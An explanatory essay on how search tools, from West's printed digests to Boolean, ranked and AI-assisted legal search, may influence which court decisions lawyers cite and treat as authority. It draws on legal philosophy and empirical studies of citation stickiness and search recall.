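# How retrieval ranking in AI legal assistants shapes which authorities count as law

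## What makes a past case count as authority?

Retrieval ranking is the order in which a search system lists the documents it finds. In law, those documents are mostly past court decisions, and the lawyers, judges and clerks who search for them seldom read the whole list. They used to work from printed indexes, and later from keyword databases and free search sites. Many now use AI legal assistants, which answer legal questions with a language model, usually after searching a collection of legal texts. The software passes only some of what it finds to the model, so the ranking affects both what the lawyer reads and what the answer is based on.

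Courts in many countries justify their decisions by citing earlier ones. If lawyers can cite only what they find, the order of search results might influence which decisions courts keep citing and, in time, what judges take the law to be. The evidence for this is mixed for older search tools and thin for AI. The answer also depends partly on what "law" means, because a case can keep its legal force after people stop reading it.

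### Precedent and the hierarchy of courts

An authority is a source, usually a past case or a statute, that a court treats as a reason for deciding a certain way. Past cases have this role especially in common-law systems, which descend from medieval English law and include those of the United States, Canada and Australia. In *What is information technology doing to the common law?*, Gageler (2014), then a justice of the High Court of Australia, gives the usual justifications for following past cases: courts should decide like cases alike, they should not have to work out every question afresh, and people should be able to predict what the law will require of them.

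Most cases set no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and argue only about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* defines a precedent as a court's decision on a disputed point of law. Later courts owe deference to the ruling on that point (the *ratio decidendi*), not to the judge's other remarks (*obiter dicta*). Identifying the ruling takes judgment. For example, when a court held a manufacturer liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposing snail in the bottle, its ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure if carelessly made. A later court must either follow a binding precedent or "distinguish" it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower rule.

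Whether a precedent binds a court depends on which court decided it. Gageler describes the typical hierarchy as three tiers: trial courts, intermediate appeal courts and one final appeal court. A decision from a higher court in the same hierarchy is binding authority, which a lower court must apply unless it can distinguish the case. Decisions from lower courts, or from courts in another hierarchy, are at best persuasive authority, which a judge may choose to follow. A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the U.S. Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for that region, the Second Circuit, but need not follow the neighboring Third Circuit. Some courts of equal rank treat each other's decisions as presumptively binding, while others treat them as only presumptively persuasive.

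In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, past cases usually have less formal force than in common-law systems. In some, lawyers can cite cases to the court, but judges can justify their decisions only by legislation or other recognised legal materials. Lawyers still search for cases and judges still tend to follow them, because a ruling by the court that would hear an appeal is good evidence of how the appeal would go.

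### From a search to an opinion

A past case usually reaches a judge through a lawyer. The lawyer searches a collection of decisions for help with a client's problem, reads some of the results, and cites a few in a brief, the written argument that each side files. The judge and the judge's clerks read both briefs, check the cases, and often look for more. Then the judge writes an opinion that cites some of these cases and perhaps others. The opinion becomes an authority itself and goes into the collection, where the next lawyer may find it.

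Judges can look beyond the briefs. In a 2007 dissent, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer listed two pages of sources, most of which neither side had cited. But Gageler thinks lower courts are much more likely to get their authorities from the lawyers or litigants before them than from their own searches. Lawyers' searches therefore influence which authorities those courts use. Researchers call the overlap between the cases cited in the briefs and those cited in the opinion "citation stickiness."

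Retrieval is selecting the documents in a collection that may bear on a question. It can work by matching words, as the standard formula BM25 does, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Ranking is putting those documents in order, which determines which ones a reader sees first and which ones they never open. Coverage is which decisions the collection contains, and a search cannot return a decision that is missing from it. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search returns, and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant.

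Suppose a collection holds 20 decisions on some point, and a search returns 50 documents, 15 of them on the point. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%. If the lawyer reads only the first ten results and six of those are on the point, recall for those ten results is 30% and precision is 60%. Reranking the same 50 documents could change the figures for the first ten but not those for the whole search. Recall also gives every relevant document the same weight, so a search that returns 19 of the 20 decisions has 95% recall even if the one it misses is the only one that binds the court.

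### Authority that grows with use

*Authority and Authorities* (2008), by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, offers one answer to why it matters which of several respectable cases a lawyer cites. It starts from what philosophers call content-independence, the idea that an authority gives people a reason to act because of where the instruction comes from, whatever they think of its content. A parent who has run out of arguments and says "Because I said so!" is relying on this idea. So is a New York trial judge who applies *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which let consumers sue a manufacturer with whom they had no contract, despite thinking the decision was a mistake.

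On this account, "persuasive authority" is an odd phrase, because a judge convinced by another court's reasoning has learned from it as she might from anyone and isn't relying on that court's authority. Schauer would rather call such sources optional. He also thinks that judges often do treat them as authorities, relying on the source rather than its reasons. For example, they write that "most courts have held" something without describing the reasoning, or they follow the Second Circuit in a securities case because of its reputation in that field. This is an experienced reader's impression, supported by examples, and Schauer says that a count would be too daunting to attempt.

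Many citations are there only because, by convention, a legal proposition needs "support". One earlier court that reached the same conclusion is enough, even if more courts have reached the opposite one. Schauer thinks it is at least arguable that a dense legal system contains such support for nearly any proposition. He does not connect this with search, but when a dozen cases would serve equally well, the one cited in the brief may simply be the one that appeared first in the search results.

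Schauer's main claim is that a source becomes an authority through "an informal, evolving, and scalar process" in which it gains authority as lawyers and judges use it more. English courts once refused to hear citations to books by living authors. In 1945 the House of Lords cited Arthur Goodhart, who was still alive. Later courts hesitated a little less, and the prohibition gradually disappeared. By 2008, Massachusetts's two appellate courts had cited Liacos's *Handbook of Massachusetts Evidence* more than a thousand times. No rule makes the book binding, but a lawyer who argued a point of evidence there without addressing it would be foolhardy. On this view, each citation also helps establish that sources of that kind are proper to cite.

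These examples concern kinds of source, or one dominant book. Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, supplies much of the argument for extending the point to single cases. He describes precedent as a social practice among judges and lawyers, in which a decision has a reputation distinct from its court's place in the hierarchy. Lawyers may be slow to cite a poorly reasoned Supreme Court decision but quick to cite an admired one from the English High Court, two levels down. A judge can find a strongly persuasive case harder to set aside than an ambiguous binding one. Gageler worries that, in long strings of citations, citation can seem to add to a case's authority even where the citing court has not analysed the case.

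*Law's Semantic Self-Portrait* (Miller, 2019) reports a 2007 study by Thomas Smith of citations to U.S. Supreme Court decisions. Of the decisions cited at least once, 9.7% had a hundred or more citations and almost 68% had ten or fewer. Smith concluded that if more citations mean more authority, authority is concentrated in a few opinions. That assumption needs care, because courts cite some cases thousands of times for a routine procedural standard that nobody disputes, and a rarely cited case may be decisive on a question that rarely comes up.

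### Authority by pedigree

Legal positivism, a rival view, holds that what the law is depends on social facts and not on whether the law is good. Positivists treat use as irrelevant and ask how a law came into being, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* calls its pedigree. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart gives the most influential version in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argues that every legal system has a "rule of recognition", which sets the tests that a rule must pass to belong to the system, such as enactment by the legislature or judicial precedent. To call a rule valid is to say that it passes these tests.

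Hart gives the example of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law. It is valid because the council made it under powers from a minister's order, the order is valid because a statute authorised it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. No further rule makes Parliament's enactments law; officials simply accept that they are. The by-law's validity does not depend on how often people obey or mention it. Hart says a rule can be valid even if most people disregard it, unless the system has a special rule under which long-neglected laws lapse. By the same reasoning, a precedent that no one has cited for thirty years is as valid as it was on the day of the judgment.

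Schauer sets his account against Hart's. He argues that formal rules rarely determine what lawyers and judges will accept as law or as a legitimate citation, and that a diffuse practice does so instead. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Hart's ultimate rule is itself a matter of practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, the rule exists only because officials practise it. Gardner, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, goes further and describes it as the accumulated work of judges who think they are applying the rule and who gradually and accidentally develop it. Hart and Schauer still differ over what practice determines. For Hart, practice fixes the tests that decide which individual rules count as law. Schauer thinks that use also raises and lowers the authority of particular sources, by degrees, whatever the official tests are.

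### Three senses of "counts as law"

Both accounts can be right about different things, and much confusion about search tools comes from failing to distinguish three ways a case can count as authority. A case is *formally valid* if a court with the power to decide the point decided it and no higher court or legislature has since displaced the ruling. It is *treated as relevant* if lawyers and judges bring it up when the question arises. Its answer is *treated as settled* if people cite it without reopening the argument. Hart's theory is about formal validity, while Schauer and Barber mostly describe the other two.

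A case can remain binding after lawyers stop citing it, as an invented example shows. In 1996 a state appeals court rules in *Harmon* that a landlord is not liable for ice on shared steps until a day after the storm ends. In 2003 the same court rules in *Ruiz* that this one-day rule does not protect a landlord whose own leaking gutter made the ice. The state's supreme court never takes up either case, and both bind every trial judge in the state. For years the usual search tool lists *Ruiz* fourth for a query about icy steps. Then a new tool lists it fortieth, because most of the opinion is about plumbing. Lawyers who read only the first ten results now cite *Harmon* alone. Trial judges who see only *Harmon* begin to write that the one-day rule is "well settled", which gives later lawyers more reason to cite *Harmon*.

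*Ruiz* is still formally valid, and any trial judge who learns of it must follow or distinguish it. But the profession no longer treats the case as relevant, and it treats a rule as settled even though that rule has an exception. As a result, a tenant who slipped on ice from a leaking gutter may lose a case she should win under binding law.

The example assumes that lawyers stop at ten results and that both sides use much the same tool. The effect is smaller if either assumption fails. The tenant's lawyer has good reason to add the word "gutter" to the search, and *Ruiz* may then come up first. The other side's duty of candour would be of limited help. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to disclose directly contrary controlling authority only if they know of it, and Schauer remarks that lawyers do not always comply even then.

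Something like what happened to *Ruiz* has happened without any ranking, through the choice of which judgments to publish. In 1960 the High Court of Australia delivered 125 judgments, and the editors of its authorised reports printed 96 of them. Of the other 29, two appeared in an unauthorised series and the rest went into an archive. Gageler writes that unreported appeal judgments still bound lower courts in theory, but "they could not be binding in practice if they could not be found".

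A precedent missed at trial can also count as authority on appeal. In *Elder v. Holloway* (1994), Elder had sued public officials for violating his rights. To overcome their immunity from damages, he had to show that the law was already clearly established. An earlier decision, *Al-Azzawy*, would have helped, but neither he nor the trial court had mentioned it. The appeals court knew of the decision but refused to let him benefit from it, reasoning that he should have presented his precedents at trial, much as he would present facts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that judges in such appeals must consider all relevant precedents, including those nobody cited or discovered in the trial court.

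## Did printed digests limit the arguments lawyers could make?

For most of the twentieth century, American lawyers searched for cases mainly in digests, printed indexes that sort summaries of points of law under fixed subject headings. The West Publishing Company produced the dominant set, so lawyers and judges across the country worked from the same headings. Some law librarians and legal scholars came to believe that these headings had shaped the law itself by making some ideas easy to find and others hard even to think of. However, they have offered more argument than evidence, and the result of the most direct test so far contradicts their claim.

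### From opinion to key number

West's digest grew out of the company's main business, printing court decisions. John B. West, a law-book salesman, began publishing the decisions of several midwestern courts together in 1879. By 1887, according to *Technological Developments in Legal Research* (Foster and Kennedy, 2000), his company's volumes covered every state and federal appellate decision that the courts chose to publish. But the volumes had no comprehensive subject index, so a lawyer with a question about icy steps could not tell which one to open.

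The digest was an index to published opinions. For each new opinion, a West editor wrote headnotes, which are short summaries of its points of law. The editor then assigned each headnote to a topic, such as Sales or Landlord and Tenant, and to a key number, which marks a subdivision of the topic. West printed the headnotes above the opinion and again in the digest, grouped by topic and key number. A lawyer could work out which topic covered the legal problem, or look up an ordinary word such as "ice" in the Descriptive Word Index, an alphabetical list that pointed to key numbers. The lawyer then read the entries and took the volumes containing the promising cases off the shelf.

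In the invented case of *Ruiz*, a landlord's leaking gutter caused the ice. An editor would probably write several headnotes for it, most of them on plumbing and one on the landlord's liability for the ice. The liability headnote would go under the same key number as *Harmon*, the case with the one-day rule, so a lawyer who looked there would see both. The digest orders entries by court and date, not by relevance, so the plumbing discussion that pushed *Ruiz* down to fortieth place in a search engine would not affect its position here. But if the editor had taken *Ruiz* for a plumbing case and filed it only under repairs, a lawyer reading the entries on ice would never find it.

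The first volume of West's *Century Digest*, which covered state and federal cases from 1658 to 1896, was the sensation of the American Bar Association's 1897 meeting. West introduced key numbers in 1908. It could produce a digest more cheaply than its rivals because it was already indexing the cases in its own reporters, and the leading competitor soon closed. Foster and Kennedy put the key number system at over 400 topics and approximately 100,000 key numbers, or about 250 per topic. The classification has lasted longer than the books, and Colorado Lawyer's *Westlaw's Key Number System* describes it as still in use.

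Lawyers could also find cases without digests. Shepard's citators, which began in 1873 as gummed strips for pasting into law reports, listed the later decisions that had cited a given case, so a lawyer with one relevant case could find others without a subject heading. *American Law Reports* printed selected cases with commentary. Even so, Foster and Kennedy write that print research was hard for new areas of law that the digest did not yet classify and for points that fell between widely separated key numbers.

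### The "universe of thinkable thoughts"

The best-known argument that digest headings shaped legal thinking comes from Robert Berring, a law professor and librarian at Berkeley. *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts* (Berring, 2000) traces the headings back to William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century Oxford lectures organized disordered English practice into categories. Christopher Columbus Langdell, the dean of Harvard Law School, built a first-year curriculum on similar lines in the 1870s, and law schools still teach much of it. Berring finds that the seven main divisions of West's digest closely relate to Langdell's view of the law, and so to Blackstone's. American lawyers therefore met much the same categories in law school, in the digest, and in opinions by judges who had learned them the same way.

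Berring takes his account of why this matters from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999). People who build a classification make many choices for convenience or as compromises. Later users grow up with the system, organise their thoughts around it, and forget that anyone made those choices. Berring argues that this gave lawyers a "conceptual universe of thinkable thoughts", and that they took one way of sorting legal ideas to be the law itself.

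Berring argues from resemblance and succession. He makes a good case that the categories lasted, but he does not identify an argument that they kept anyone from making. He also does not separate the digest's influence from that of the law schools, where a lawyer who had never opened a digest would still have learned to tell a contract problem from a tort problem. Berring might not mind this objection, since he describes Blackstone, Langdell and West as having become entangled in one system, but it makes his essay weak evidence about search tools in particular.

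Jean Stefancic and Richard Delgado, who write about race and law reform, make a more pointed accusation in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (2012), which first appeared in 1989. They argue that commercial indexes confine thought to "predetermined channels" and so protect the existing order, making reform "difficult even to imagine". The indexes they mean are West's headnotes, the Library of Congress subject headings, and the *Index to Legal Periodicals*. The article's subtitle calls these three a "triple helix", an allusion to DNA and the way it copies itself.

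The claim that printed digests limited lawyers' arguments could mean that a lawyer with an unusual idea would struggle to find cases that support it, or that the lawyer wouldn't have the idea in the first place. The first, practical claim fits what Foster and Kennedy report about new and in-between areas of law. The second, psychological claim is much bolder and much harder to check.

The examples in *Rodrigo's Reappraisal* (Delgado and Stefancic, 2021) mostly support the practical claim. The paper is an imagined conversation in which Rodrigo tells an older colleague, a law professor, about a lawyer who defends poor tenants against eviction from public housing. The usual searches lead to the usual arguments, which the other side knows how to answer, and the index may have no entry yet for "gentrification" or "renters' strikes". This is plausible but hypothetical, and the paper gives no actual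 eviction case that a lawyer lost because a heading was missing. The example also gives little support to the psychological claim, because a lawyer who tries to look up "renters' strikes" has already thought of them.

Their other legal example is a real dispute over an Arizona law against courses like the Mexican American Studies program in Tucson's schools. The students sued and lost, then won a retrial in which the judge held the law unconstitutional. The professor in the dialogue wonders whether an indexer would file the decision under "School curricula—un-American" or "educational discrimination—remedies for". That choice could well affect which lawyers found the case later, much as the filing of *Ruiz* would. But both headings are made up, and the students' lawyers made their argument and won before any indexer had filed the decision. The example shows how an editor might make a useful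 precedent hard to find, though it isn't evidence that headings stop lawyers from making new arguments.

Rodrigo's own theory of classification is also hard to reconcile with the psychological claim. He tells the professor that people first want something, then look for words and concepts to help them describe it. If so, a lawyer whose client will lose under the familiar headings has a strong reason to look outside them.

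### Did the headings follow the cases?

Berring credits the phrase "thinkable thoughts" to Daniel Dabney, a former library science teacher who went to work for West. In 2007 Dabney published a defence of the Key Number System. Custer quotes it at length and disputes most of it in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts Versus the Facts of Empirical Research* (2010).

Dabney defends the Key Number System by appealing to literary warrant, the principle that indexers create headings only for ideas already present in the literature they index, not for subjects that might or ought to exist. If the system has a conservative bias, Dabney argues, the bias comes from the cases. Case law relies on precedent, so a faithful index of it will be conservative too.

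That answers the charge that West's editors steered the law, but Dabney also writes that an idea with no counterpart in the system "becomes an unthinkable thought", and that its absence can make the idea harder to consider. He counts the closed list of headings as a merit, because lawyers can learn from it which ideas are important.

Custer, a law librarian at the University of Kansas, thinks literary warrant and the closed list contradict each other. Literary warrant means the headings should include whatever is in the cases, but under the closed list, a new idea can be added only if it matches something already there.

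The two principles are easier to reconcile if new headings appear well after the cases they cover. Suppose a court accepts a new argument, and an editor files the decision under the nearest existing key number. A second court accepts it in a different kind of dispute, and an editor files that decision elsewhere. Until there are enough such cases for West to create a heading, a lawyer looking for them has to guess where they are. Before the first decision, there is no case to find, because no court has accepted the argument. The digest's effect therefore depends largely on how long the cases stay scattered, which neither Dabney nor Custer measures.

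John B. West was aware of the problem. In a 1909 article that Custer quotes, he rejected rigid classification and wanted the headings to change gradually with the case law. He wrote that "we no longer need such titles as Piracy" and that earlier generations had not needed titles for street railways, electricity or telegraphs.

Custer's best evidence against the claim that digests made some legal ideas unthinkable is the history of "dog law". Dabney had imagined a buyer whose new dog turns out to be mangy. He said a trained lawyer would see a warranty problem in a sale and open the digest at Sales. West's scheme had no category for "dog law", and Dabney thought only computer searching for words had made such a category possible. Custer found a 1927 annotation on the constitutionality of "dog laws", more than eighty law review articles from before 1980 that use the phrase "dog law", and books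 on the subject going back to the nineteenth century. Lawyers had evidently thought about dog law without West's help. The example is small and dog law does not challenge the social order, so it leaves open whether more radical ideas fared as well.

Custer's counts of search results are less convincing. Dabney argued that a searcher could never list all the words a court might use for a chattel (a piece of movable property), whereas an editor could file all such cases together. Custer replies that a search for "chattel" returned more than 10,000 documents, but Dabney was talking about the cases that never use the word.

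Custer also surveyed lawyers to test a 1990 argument by the law librarian Peter Schanck that key numbers and headnotes had little or no effect on the law. Schanck said that lawyers use several tools and that some never open a digest. He also said that they search for facts more than for doctrines, and that by the time they are reading the cases they have forgotten the headings. Custer wrote to 526 lawyers in Douglas County, Kansas, and got 121 replies, 31 of them from law professors. All but three used more than one research tool. Only 56 used West's digests, and 17 used them frequently. Of the 56, 38 said they scanned all or most of the cases under several key numbers. Custer concluded that the digest was "a minor player".

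The survey fits Schanck's account of how lawyers work, but it came too late to settle the historical question. By then, 100 of the 121 respondents used at least one online source, and Berring had written a decade earlier that the old universe was dying. Low use of the digest around 2009 is what he would have expected, and it is little evidence of how lawyers worked in 1950. Schanck's point about forgotten headings also proves less than it seems to, because a lawyer who reads every case under four key numbers may ignore the labels but has still read only the cases that West's editors put there.

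### Counting the cases that briefs and opinions share

If Berring's thesis is right, lawyers and judges who all worked from one closed set of headings should often have arrived at the same cases. Their agreement should have weakened once computers let people search for any word. *Electronically Manufactured Law* (Kuh 2008) compares print and electronic research in detail. Researchers can check both predictions by measuring citation stickiness.

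Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, call a citation sticky if it appears in at least one party's brief and again in the court's opinion. An opinion's stickiness is the percentage of its cited cases that also appear in the briefs. A 2017 opinion from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited 33 cases, two of which were in the briefs, so its stickiness was 6%. A Seventh Circuit opinion from the same year cited 11 cases, all of them in the briefs, so its stickiness was 100%.

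For their baseline, Bennardo and Chew took the first 25 suitable opinions of 2017 from each of the 13 federal appeals courts. They used only published opinions with a named author, and left out appeals with supplemental briefs or briefs from outsiders. The 325 opinions cited 7,552 cases, and 3,699 of them (49%) were also in a brief. Most of the rest probably came from research by the judges and their staff. Only 16% of the 23,479 cases cited in the briefs appeared in the opinions. Even when both sides had cited a case, the court cited it only 38% of the time.

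Kirschenfeld and Chew (2021), in *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts*, applied the measure to samples of decisions by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, from 1957, 1987 and 2017. They chose these years to represent the print era, the transition to computers and the digital era. The parties and the judges agreed less about which cases mattered in 1957 than in either of the later years, and the difference was significant. Hannon and Robbins (2022), introducing the published article in *Preface*, note that earlier scholarship had predicted more agreement in the print era. Bennardo and Chew found a rate of 55% (240 of 436 cases) in their own Fourth Circuit sample for 2017.

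This is the best evidence against the idea that the digest gave the profession a shared set of cases, but it comes from one court in three years. Other comparisons between the print and digital eras show no such rise. Bennardo and Chew summarise an early count by Thomas Marvell, who studied an unnamed northern state's supreme court and, as a check, the Sixth Circuit. They also report a First Circuit count by Chad Oldfather and colleagues. The table compares those results with the 2017 figures, with percentages for single circuits calculated from the 2017 totals.

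| Court | Period | Opinions | Opinion citations also in a brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| State supreme court (Marvell) | 1971–72 | 112 | 48% |
| Sixth Circuit (Marvell) | 1970s | 30 | 55% |
| First Circuit (Oldfather and colleagues) | published 2012 | 30 | 35% |
| All 13 federal appeals courts (Bennardo and Chew) | 2017 | 325 | 49% |
| Sixth Circuit (Bennardo and Chew) | 2017 | 25 | 49% |
| First Circuit (Bennardo and Chew) | 2017 | 25 | 57% |
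| Fourth Circuit (Bennardo and Chew) | 2017 | 25 | 55% |

Marvell's overall rate is almost the same as the 2017 rate, and Bennardo and Chew inferred that the move from books to databases had made little difference to stickiness. In the Sixth Circuit the rate was, if anything, higher in the 1970s. The two figures for the First Circuit are 22 points apart, although both studies date from the digital era. Part of that gap may come from different counting rules, since Marvell and Oldfather counted "authorities" and Bennardo and Chew counted almost only cases. Still, samples of 25 or 30 opinions from one court can evidently differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to books or computers.

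Complaints from the print era are consistent with the 1957 figures. In 1950 Arthur Vanderbilt, the chief justice of New Jersey, had court staff compare a year's opinions with the briefs. In 82% of his own court's opinions, the judges had cited at least one New Jersey case that neither side had mentioned. He blamed poor briefs. One missing case was enough for an opinion to be counted, so the figure is a poor measure of the overall rate of missed cases, but sharing a digest clearly did not lead lawyers and judges to all the same cases.

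Other changes between 1957 and 2017 could also have affected the rate. Federal appeals courts came to handle many times more appeals, and a judge with less time for each one might take more cases from the briefs. Law clerks may have had the opposite effect. Several of the clerks Marvell interviewed said they hardly used the briefs, or used them only as a starting point, so a court with more clerks might cite more cases that the parties never mentioned.

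Longer briefs can also raise stickiness by chance. Suppose 100 cases would serve equally well on the points in an appeal, and the court picks 20 of them without looking at the briefs. If the briefs cite 30 of the 100, about six of the court's 20 will match, and the opinion will be 30% sticky. If the briefs cite 60, about 12 will match, and stickiness doubles to 60%, even though nobody has changed how they search or think. In the 2017 sample, the briefs in an average appeal cited about 72 cases and the opinion about 23, so a change in the briefs' length could have a large effect.

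Stickiness also doesn't directly measure what Berring described, which was a universe of concepts. One key number can hold dozens of cases that state the same rule, so a lawyer and a judge in 1957 might have opened the digest at the same page, accepted the same rule, and cited different cases for it. Bennardo and Chew make a similar point about their own results, noting that when ten or twenty cases state the same proposition, different citations need not mean any disagreement about the law.

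The measure cannot detect the problem that worried Delgado and Stefancic, which is that some arguments are never made. If the landlord's lawyer, the tenant's lawyer and the judge all look under the heading for ice and miss *Ruiz*, they may cite only *Harmon*. The opinion would then be 100% sticky, even though the tenant would have lost a case she should have won.

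## What changed when lawyers moved from digests to computer search?

With a digest, lawyers looked for cases under headings that an editor had chosen. Computer search, which reached law firms in the 1970s, let them search the text of the opinions themselves. Many law librarians and legal scholars expected this to change which cases lawyers found and what they argued. Few researchers have tested those expectations, and they have found little support for them. Computers did help change the courts' rules about which decisions a lawyer may cite.

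### Searching by word

A Boolean search returns every document that meets a condition, and no others. The searcher writes the condition by joining words with AND, OR and NOT. LEXIS, which opened to lawyers in 1973, applied such conditions to the full text of opinions. A lawyer whose client had slipped might type "landlord AND (ice OR icy) AND (steps OR stairs)" and also require some of the words to appear close together. The lawyer controls what counts as a match and can always work out why a case is missing.

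With computer search, the lawyer loses the editor's help. Sometimes that is a gain, because a search for the right words would find *Ruiz*, the invented leaking-gutter case, even if West's editor had misfiled it. But if the judge had written throughout about "frozen runoff on the stoop", an editor would have recognised a case about ice on steps, while the search would miss it because the opinion contained none of the words for ice or steps that the lawyer typed. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, an early analysis of LEXIS, describes the same trade-off, in which the researcher escapes formal indexing but is bound by the words the documents use.

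### How much the searchers missed

The best-known test of how well people guess those words used documents from a lawsuit rather than a collection of cases. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program. They tested it on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages), including letters, memos and meeting minutes, that lawyers were to use in defending a large corporate lawsuit.

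The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into searches and sent back copies of the documents they found. The lawyers marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that the paralegals had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the level the lawyers had said they needed for the defence.

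Blair and Maron then estimated how many relevant documents the paralegals had missed. They drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection where they most expected to find some, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. They calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents the paralegals retrieved were relevant, but the searches found only an estimated 20% of all the relevant documents. Recall for single requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one search reached the 75% that the lawyers thought they were getting every time. These recall figures are upper limits, because any relevant documents outside the sampled parts would lower them.

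The lawyers could not tell what the searches had missed, because they saw only the documents that came back, and four in five of those were useful. Recall was also low when a lawyer ran the searches instead of a paralegal. When Blair and Maron had a lawyer redo five of them, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference too small to mean much with five requests.

The searches missed documents that used different words. One request concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several names. But people who might have been to blame had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. Another request concerned "trap correction". Blair and Maron found documents that called it "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", and others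 by its inventor, who called it the "Roman circle method". In the city where engineers had tested it, people called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron stopped searching after more than 40 hours at the terminal, with no reason to think they had found every name for it.

Some single words returned more than 10,000 documents, so searchers had to require additional words, each of which excluded some relevant documents. If five words each appear independently in 70% of the relevant documents, a search requiring all five will find about 17% of those documents. Blair and Maron put the figure below 3% because they also assumed a 70% chance that the searcher would think of each word. Both estimates are probably too low, since documents about the same event tend to share vocabulary, but they show why the long, careful queries in this test did so badly.

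The 20% figure does not apply directly to case law. Judges state legal tests in set phrases copied from earlier opinions, and they have less reason to avoid the word "accident" than an engineer involved in one. A lawyer looking for authority also seldom needs three-quarters of the cases on a point. But judges describe facts in many ways, and a lawyer searching case law, like the defence lawyers, sees only what the search returns.

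Blair and Maron also didn't have anyone search the same documents through a manual index, so they could not show that an index would have done better. They thought earlier tests had favoured full-text search because the collections held fewer than 760 documents. Gerard Salton (1986), a computer scientist who had run one of those tests, replied that studies comparing automatic systems with manual indexing did not show manual indexing to be better.

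Kuh describes a smaller comparison that is closer to ordinary legal research. Lee Peoples had 28 law students answer questions with print digests and with electronic searches. The students did slightly better with print on factual questions and slightly better with computers on questions about rules. Critics of computers had predicted the opposite, that word searches would work well for facts and badly for abstract rules. Overall the students got more answers right with print, yet they said word searching was the most effective method and felt sure of their answers sooner with it. With 28 students, the differences in accuracy prove little. The misplaced confidence is more interesting because the defence lawyers had it too.

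### Searching by rank

A ranked search lists documents in order of estimated relevance. STAIRS already had a simple version, which could sort up to 200 retrieved documents by how often the search words occurred in them. In 1992, Westlaw introduced a fuller version, in which the lawyer types a question in ordinary words and the program scores the opinions in the collection and lists the highest scores first. With a formula such as BM25, a rare word like "gutter" adds more to an opinion's score than a common one like "landlord". An opinion can score well without containing every word, so adding words to a question no longer excludes the opinions that lack them.

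With computer search, lawyers give up control over what counts as a match. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) lists some of the decisions that a vendor's engineers make instead. They decide whether a five-word search can return an opinion containing only four of the words, how close together the words should be, which words the program reduces to their roots, which legal phrases it recognises without quotation marks, and which synonyms it adds. Vendors treat most of this as a trade secret.

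A ranked search also gives the lawyer fewer warnings. A Boolean search that matches nothing returns nothing, and one that returns 900 cases is obviously too broad. A ranked search nearly always produces a full first page, even when the collection has no case on point. A lawyer who does not see *Ruiz* there cannot tell whether the program failed to match "frozen runoff" with "ice", made the match but gave the opinion a low score, or never had the opinion.

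Mart, a law librarian at the University of Colorado, tested how much these hidden decisions matter. She ran the same searches, limited to the same jurisdictions, in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, and compared the first ten cases each returned. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one of the six databases, and about 7% appeared in all six. By Mart's measure, 67% of Westlaw's results were relevant, compared with 57% of Lexis Advance's and about 40% for each of the other four.

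Mart attributes the variety in results to six groups of engineers bringing different assumptions to the same problem. Some of it could instead come from differences in coverage, since she had to assume that the six companies held much the same published federal cases. Some of the variety is harmless, because several cases often state the same rule. But where only four results in ten are relevant, irrelevant cases fill the other six places, and a case that matters may rank just below them. Mart advises researchers to run several searches in several databases.

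In 1950 two lawyers on opposite sides of a case would probably have used the same digests. In 2017 they could type the same question into two databases and read mostly different cases. But if both used Westlaw, they could get the same ten cases in the same order for the same question. Ranked search might therefore make lawyers' reading more varied or more alike than it was with digests, depending on how many use the same product and how similarly they phrase their questions.

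### Predictions about argument

Kuh's predictions about electronic research rest on the digest having little influence on lawyers who search by computer. These lawyers do not have to fit a client's problem into one of West's topics. They usually open an opinion after seeing only a snippet of its text, without an editor's summary of the case. Because opening a case takes seconds, they also read more opinions, including some they give only a one-in-ten chance of being useful, which a lawyer in a library would have left on the shelf.

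Kuh uses experiments in cognitive psychology to consider how this change might affect lawyers. In one, people understood a baffling paragraph about arranging things into groups much better if they also saw its title, "Washing Clothes". In another, people estimated the lengths of eight lines. Those who saw the four short lines labelled A and the four long ones labelled B judged the lines within each group to be more alike, and the two groups further apart, than people who saw no labels. Kuh thinks digest headings affected lawyers in the same way. A print researcher would have found *Doe v. Celebrity Cruises* under the topic Ferries, beside a sentence explaining that ferries and cruise ships have the same duty to carry passengers safely. An electronic researcher could find the case without that context and interpret it differently.

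From this Kuh predicts "diversity in framing", meaning that lawyers with similar facts will choose a wider range of legal theories. The choice of theory can decide a case. From 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal Sentencing Guidelines against repeated constitutional challenges, including arguments about the separation of powers and double jeopardy. In 2005 an argument about the right to a jury trial largely defeated them. Kuh doesn't claim that computer search produced the winning theory.

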